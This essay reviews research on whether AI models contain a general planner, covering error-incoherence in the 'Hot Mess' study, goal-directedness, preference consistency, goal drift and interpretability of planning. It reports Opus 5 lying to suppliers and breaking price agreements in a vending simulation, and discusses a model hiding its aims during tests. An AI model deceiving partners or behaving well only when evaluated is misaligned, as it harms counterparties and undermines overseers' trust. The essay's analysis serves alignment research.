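### Two ways of being wrong

A kitchen scale can be wrong in two ways. It may always read 50 grams too high, or it may give a different reading each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error AI models make. They ran each model on the same question many times and split its error into

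error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure is error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

At 0% the model makes the same mistake every time, as a system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal would, and at 100% its mistakes have no consistent direction.

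Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes less erratic. Model B below is wrong far less often than model A and its answers scatter less, but its error-incoherence is higher.

| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The questions came from two multiple-choice exams (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), the coding benchmark SWE-bench, and a set about the model's attitude to things like being switched off. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost from one run to the next. They chose that example because it was among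 the most variable.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

When the researchers sorted questions by how long models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every task and every leading model. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers also split the answers to each question into two halves, one with shorter reasoning and one with longer. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the half with longer reasoning.

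That still may not reveal much about the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear no matter who answered them.

The coding result is easier to interpret, because the measure takes a simple form there. If a model's code passes a certain test in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence for that test is therefore

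*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

which is just the pass rate. A test that the model never passes counts as a perfectly coherent failure, even if the code breaks in a different way each time. A model that goes from passing a test 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time becomes much more "incoherent" on it.

Across many tests, the measure is high when failures fall mostly on tests the model passes in other runs. So on SWE-bench, as tasks got longer, more of the failures were on work the model could do, but not reliably. We would expect this if random slips accumulate over a long run, and it fits the error-recovery explanation better than the missing-core one.

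Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging *E* of them divided the variance by about *E* and did not change the bias. If squared bias is 0.10 and variance is 0.30, averaging ten answers cuts error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. But an agent can't average some actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the inconsistency caused by natural variation in reasoning length.

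### Larger models and the hot mess theory

If scaling gradually assembled a single planner with the wrong aim, larger models should fail more consistently. In the Qwen3 models, which share a design and go up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions became less consistent, although Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

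The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and five million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

Soares expects the reverse, that the machinery for reaching goals will arrive before the right goal does. But every training example in this experiment moved towards the same correct point, so the training data fully specified the goal. The experiment therefore has little bearing on Soares's argument, which concerns goals that training doesn't fully specify.

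The study grew out of the "hot mess theory", which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, proposed in 2023. The theory is that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. The survey measured only the impressions of 11 people, but they may have been noticing something real. A commenter on the later dispute agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it can do far more.

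*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an entity's effective capability is roughly

total capability × fraction applied coherently

This formula allows for a threshold in agency. If the fraction of capability applied coherently jumped from 20% to 80%, effective capability would quadruple without any new skill. The formula also shows why a hot mess isn't necessarily weak. A system with 100 units of capability that applies 30% of them coherently has 30 effective units, while one with 20 units that applies 90% has 18.

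### The dispute over what the study means

Soon after its release, the LessWrong writer RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper defines "incoherence" technically but draws conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost totally incoherent by the paper's measure, yet he sees no reason why it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. He also thinks the results on model size weigh somewhat against the theory. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions.

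One of the researchers accepted part of this, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", which the revised paper changes to "error-incoherence". The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and calls the increase in incoherence on long tasks their most robust finding.

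Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post but defended the paper. He said he would much rather have RobertM's nearly unbiased model than a biased one, because any unintended goal the nearly unbiased model pursued would vary between copies and over time. He also argued that measured trends in present models are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. That may be true of trends that hold across many models, but the trend with model size changes direction depending on how hard the question is.

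Another commenter asked how agents could be growing less coherent when the whole industry is racing to extend METR's time horizon. Both can happen, because a longer horizon means agents fail less often on tasks of a given length, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. Sohl-Dickstein says companies work very hard to reduce the failure rate and hardly try to influence error-incoherence.

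A commenter, David Johnston, made the most useful contribution to the threshold debate by asking what kind of failure a general core would produce. If a system is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective, it should fail in the same way each time, because it would consistently take the best route to that objective. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence against a general core that has acquired the wrong goal, though Johnston regards the paper as extremely weak evidence on this point.

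His rule has at least two exceptions. The best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors picks each move at random with equal probability, so her play varies greatly between games even though her planning is faultless. RobertM's exception is more worrying. A system that hid its real aims would behave well during tests, and its few errors there could be as scattered as any other system's. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive system fails consistently, so its failures would be measured as bias, but this applies only if the measurements include occasions when the system acts on its real aims.

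Variance can also have several causes, which call for different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of what it was told, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has all the information and still chooses badly. The essay predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency, and proposes repeating the relevant facts just before the agent decides. If that fixed most failures, better memory might make agents far more consistent without changing how they plan, much as it raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

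### How fully models use their abilities

A model may also fail to apply a skill that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and a model that made full use of its measuring skill would reach 18. If it reaches 17, it has gained two of the three possible centimetres, so its goal-directedness is two thirds. A model that measures poorly can still score 100% if it makes full use of the skill it has. The score therefore separates effort from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that simpler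 behavioural measures tend to confuse the two.

The researchers estimated the best result a model's skills allowed by testing each skill separately and then simulating an agent that always used those skills. In the tower task, the model could measure each block any number of times, but every reading was noisy. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final task combined everything.

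Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, although no task involved more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger task. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

If no planner coordinates a model's skills, we would expect a gap between what the model can do in isolation and what it does as part of a job. But by early 2025 the gap was already small in the best models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to 100% on the hardest tasks that the data couldn't rule out full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour. A model can evidently use nearly all of its skills on a small task without being able to manage a long one.

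Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, so goal-directedness may be a trait of the model, but all the tasks used the same blocks. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, a group that includes nearly all current agents, because those models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Some of the best evidence for growing consistency comes from asking models what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles like the earlier one of tea, coffee and cocoa. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes on average, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. A single scale of values also predicted models' choices steadily better as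 the models got larger.

Newer models are also consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, then used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Models much less capable than the best can therefore answer such questions consistently.

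They also do not show that a model acts on its ranking. Outcomes a model says it prefers may not work as incentives, which is the problem named in the paper's title. Shah's objection to the theoretical coherence arguments applies here too, because a set of choices can fit a scale of values even if the chooser is not pursuing anything.

The rankings may also depend on how the question is asked. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that models' judgements shift with the method of asking, the order of the options and superficial wording, and argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. This is compatible with the low rate of cycles. If a model ranked tea above coffee above cocoa in one wording and reversed the order in another, neither wording would produce a cycle, but the model would have no stable preference among the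 drinks.

Models are less consistent when they have to put numbers on someone else's preferences. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $240 for another, she should be willing to pay $60 to swap the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on judgements like these and found large inconsistencies that no single scale of values could explain. These were guesses about other people, so they don't bear directly on the models' own aims, but the results suggest that consistency in simple choices doesn't carry over to every task that involves values.

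### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent with a stable aim should keep it after hours of work. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents over more than 100,000 tokens while they faced competing goals. All of them tended to drift from their instructions when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course. The longer they ran, the more they seemed to continue whatever pattern was most common in their recent history.

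Later agents resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued to drift. A planner that checked each action against the original instruction should have noticed the problem. The agents' steadiness therefore seems to have come at least partly from continuing a good record. Similarly, the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when their record was full of mistakes.

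Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep to a goal for months. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed its vending machine well in its best run, but in its shortest run it failed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated deliveries as having arrived before they had, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and sent emergency messages about continuing fees. The hot mess theory emphasises this kind of variation between runs of the same model on the same task.

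The current version is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that agents run the business for a simulated year, suppliers may try to cheat them, and the score averages five runs. In another version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Models have clearly become better at staying in business, but because the rules changed, it is impossible to say how much they improved or whether the improvement came in one step.

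However, staying in business for a year doesn't require much planning. *AutoVend* (2026) puts agents in charge of a network of machines that draw on a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules. Those rules work the same way every time and always serve the same purpose, but they contain no planner. So even perfectly consistent behaviour would be weak evidence of general planning, unless it continued in situations that no rule had covered.

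### Coherent success and coherent failure

None of these measures shows a sudden change between one generation of models and the next. That is only mild evidence against a threshold, because few of the studies could have detected one. Preferences became steadily more consistent as models grew larger, but a model can have consistent preferences without acting on them. The studies of goal drift and vending machines found improvement between 2025 and 2026, but compared too few models under the same conditions to show whether it was gradual or sudden. Everitt and colleagues' measure would be the best suited to finding a jump if someone applied it to every new model on tasks lasting days.

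An agent that succeeds coherently need not fail coherently. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 different jobs many times, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The first fails at random, in 5% of its runs of every job. The second does 950 of the jobs perfectly and fails at the other 50 every time, because those jobs give it a chance to do something its users wouldn't want. By the pass-rate formula, the first agent's error-incoherence is 95% and the second's is 0%. Either could be a general planner. The first would have the right goal and make occasional slips, while the second would have a slightly different goal and pursue it well.

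Erratic failures are therefore evidence against a system being a skilled planner with the wrong goal, but not against its being a planner at all. If crossing an agency threshold produced a planner with the same goals as its users, error-incoherence might even rise, because almost all the remaining errors would be random slips.

Recent agents also show that succeeding through coherent behaviour can involve coherent misconduct. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 won by pretending to agree on prices with its rivals and then undercutting them. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. This misconduct was coherent because it served the same end as the rest of the agent's work, making money. Hägele and colleagues allow for such cases, warning that AI may coherently pursue goals that its developers chose badly and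 trained into it. An agent trained to maximise profit could behave this way without any hidden aim of its own, and could gradually get better at it with each release.

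## Whether models contain a general planner

Both a fixed set of inventory rules and a general planner can run a vending business consistently. To tell which one a model uses, researchers have to look at what happens inside it before it acts.

For a model to have suddenly formed a single planner that handles both chess and tax returns, it must represent steps it hasn't taken yet, and those representations must drive what it does. The same machinery must produce the plans for both tasks. That machinery must also have formed over a short stretch of training, and not separately for each task.

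### Reading a plan and changing it

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from them. For example, a researcher might record a model's activations just before it writes the second line of each of a thousand poems, then train a probe to predict how each line will end. If the probe predicts well on new poems, the activations already carried information about the ending.

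But the model may never have used the information the probe found. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning. A powerful probe might also do some of the planning itself.

One way to test whether a model uses the information is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) did this with pairs of poems. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one poem and "fear" in the other. When they copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, the model ended its next line with "appear", so those activations had affected its choice of rhyme.

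### What probes found in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how much probes can reveal about a model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

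The agent chose a best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating a grid, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as usually moving right.

The researchers then trained a probe to rebuild the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the rebuilt map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

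If the model works from a blurred map, some of its wrong moves should be right on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the rebuilt one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence for this is reasonable but not very strong. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on one map has a fair chance of being right on another. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the rebuilt one (about 87% against 82.5%), perhaps because the probe had to place the agent and the goal in one square each.

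Another probe tried to read the agent's next ten moves all at once.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier for the probe to read and later moves harder. Making the probe larger didn't consistently help, which suggests that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself. But random guessing is an easy standard to beat. Someone who knew only that the goal was far to the right could guess "right" five times and often be correct.

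The researchers also replaced the model's activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the map or just before the model named its move. Replacing every layer at the map is close to giving the model a different map. The study therefore found something like a rough plan in the activations but did not show that the model followed it.

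The agent's behaviour around keys suggests that it was partly following learned associations. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a third test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. A planner that searched only for a way to the goal would have no reason to detour for a useless key.

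### Plans that drive behaviour

Researchers have had more success with interventions on networks that play games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes and interventions to argue that an agent had learned to plan in Sokoban, although its designers had given it no search procedure. In some levels, the researchers edited the agent's representations to encourage better play.

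In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to judge without considering later moves. By patching the network's activations, they found that those at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. The network was evidently using information about later moves. But they followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives, as a search would.

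*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network considers several lines of play and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network that contains a planner doesn't always act on its plans.

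Training can therefore produce planning that nobody designed. However, Leela's look-ahead works only for chess.

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity that stand for those concepts) were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words in the line to suit "habit". They also injected a planned word into each of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

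Hanna and Ameisen base a strict definition of planning on this work. A model plans forward if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words that lead up to the later one, as "like a starving" leads up to "rabbit". Haiku did both, but its plan covered only one line of verse.

### A shared workspace

The best evidence that plans for different tasks share something comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated which change in the model's activations would, on average, make it more likely to output that word now or later. They could then list the concepts the model was primed to mention at any moment, including ones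 it never mentioned.

About 25 of these word-like directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience in which the brain's specialised processes make their results available to all the others.

When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the concept "spider" appeared in the workspace, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps also worked on plans. After a line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". With "light" in place of "fight", it wrote "morning light", so the swap changed an earlier word as well as the rhyme. In a simple game with two options, the workspace held words like "repeat" or "switch" before the model chose,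 and exchanging them reversed its choice. The plans for the poem and the game were therefore in the same format.

Many different processes can read that format. When "France" was replaced with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. Of 192 such swaps across 16 types of question, 76 produced the intended answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between numbers worked poorly.

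Parts of a model can share a workspace without sharing a planner. For example, a model could look up capitals and languages by separate routes that both start from the same concept. Changing that concept would change both answers, even if the routes used entirely different methods and the workspace itself did no planning.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest workspace concepts at each position, across a range of layers. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it did much worse at multi-step questions, translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets. Trivia takes very little planning, so this looks more like damage to a shared memory than the loss of a planner. To find a shared planner, researchers would need to identify the machinery that proposes actions and compares their results. If disabling it ruined the model's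 plans for poems, programs and journeys but the model could still answer trivia, that would be strong evidence for a general planner.

The workspace still makes a jump in agency somewhat easier to imagine, because a general planner that formed in a model that already had one could use it to reach much of the model's knowledge. But the workspace itself doesn't seem to have caused a jump. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their main results in Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was only about one and a half times that of GPT-5, released three months earlier.

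### Planning in larger models

If planning arrives suddenly, one might expect it to be absent from small models and fully formed in slightly larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this pattern in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only if the model is already set to produce "accountant" after it.

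The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle two did better as size increased, and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In a similar test, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Interventions showed that the middle models already had part of the mechanism. Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and multiplying their strength by five greatly improved performance on "an" sentences that a model had got wrong. Far fewer of these features were active when the middle models failed than when they succeeded. This looks like a crude ability becoming more reliable, as Christiano would expect.

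The models were worse at planning whole lines of verse. Steering the largest model towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the earlier words in the line didn't set up that rhyme any better than they did without steering. The model sometimes prepared for short phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen found that different planning tasks used different circuits, and describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities". They suggest that a model first learns to plan where planning is common and most reduces its training errors. Their findings are good evidence for the piecemeal view, but only for models that are small by current standards.

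Ma and Rui found a much sharper change. They studied three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and examined the activations between the first and second lines of a couplet. In all three families, probes found more information there about the coming rhyme in larger models. But replacing those activations often redirected the rhyme in only one model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, where it did so 67% of the time. The rate was 0% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 1% or 2% in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

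This is roughly what a hidden threshold might look like, with information building up gradually until a model suddenly begins to use it. It also shows why a successful probe can mislead. But Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of poems, and without a Gemma-3 model between the two sizes, they couldn't tell how abrupt the change was.

Rhyming didn't improve sharply when the mechanism changed. The other models kept referring back to the last word of the first line. Replacing the activations at that word redirected the rhyme 90% of the time in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 85% of the time in the larger one. Ma and Rui report that Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, also found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on that word. Most of the effect in the largest Gemma came from five attention heads, components that move information from one position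 to another. These heads may have passed along only the sound to match, without any choice of word, which would be closer to recording the rhyme than to planning the line.

None of these studies of model size covers the agents that now do long tasks. Hanna and Ameisen think reinforcement learning could put more pressure on models to plan. In ordinary pretraining, a model that picks the wrong article, such as "a" instead of "an", sees the correct one before it predicts the next word, so it doesn't have to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model often has to continue from what it wrote. Today's agents may therefore plan more than the models in these studies.

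### Planning that appears during training

It is better to measure suddenness by following one network as it learns. Comparing models of different sizes works poorly, because each size is a separate network with its own training run.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained small transformers to find a path through a branching graph. They first learned to step to any neighbouring point, a heuristic that would be right a quarter of the time with four branches. On some versions of the task, accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%, apparently because the network had found the whole strategy all at once. On other versions, the network never found the strategy and memorised the training examples instead.

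This is a small example of an agency threshold, since planning replaces a heuristic over a short stretch of training. But tracing only part of a path may not help a network choose its first step, so a task like this may offer little reward for planning slightly better. Most real work does reward partial progress. For example, an agent that plans half of a software project well still saves people time.

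Language models also acquire some narrow skills abruptly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B, a small model, went from near chance to above 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, a little over 1% of a run that continued to at least 286 billion. OLMo-1B, a model of similar size, acquired the same skill more gradually, in several stages.

Small jumps like these don't add up to a general threshold unless many happen together. If a model learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at different times, its overall ability will rise smoothly. A developer could look for a general threshold by repeating the same interventions on versions of a model saved throughout its training, using poems, mazes and programs. If all three tasks began to depend on the same components within a few saved versions, the missing-core explanation would look much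 stronger.

### Planning on the page

Looking for a planner inside the model may miss much of the planning, because agents that reason at length could do it in the text they write. They write down options, reject some and keep a list of what to do next. A model might then have only modest planning machinery inside it, while the agent as a whole plans very well.

Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this. Removing the strongest workspace concepts damaged the model's answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They attribute the difference to the model not having to hold the steps in its workspace once it has written them down.

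Written reasoning could also make a planner general fairly easily, because a model can list the options, predict where each one leads, choose the best and check the result whether it is preparing a tax return or planning a train journey. A threshold would then be a sudden change in how much written reasoning improves a model's performance. Suppose one model completes 40% of coding tasks without written reasoning and 45% with it, while its successor completes 42% without it and 80% with it. If the gain grew just as much in law, travel and chemistry, the successor would probably have learned a general way to use its own notes. Researchers could test whether it relies on those notes by changing a step in a written plan and seeing whether its actions changed to match.

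A model's written plan doesn't always show how it reached its decision. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised fact about the last digits. A model can also produce a sensible-looking plan by imitating thousands of similar ones in its training data, so a written plan may be no better evidence of a general planner than the model's behaviour is.

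GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that good play doesn't always depend on long written reasoning. If Astra was planning its moves, much of that planning presumably happened in its activations, and researchers would need probes and interventions to find it.
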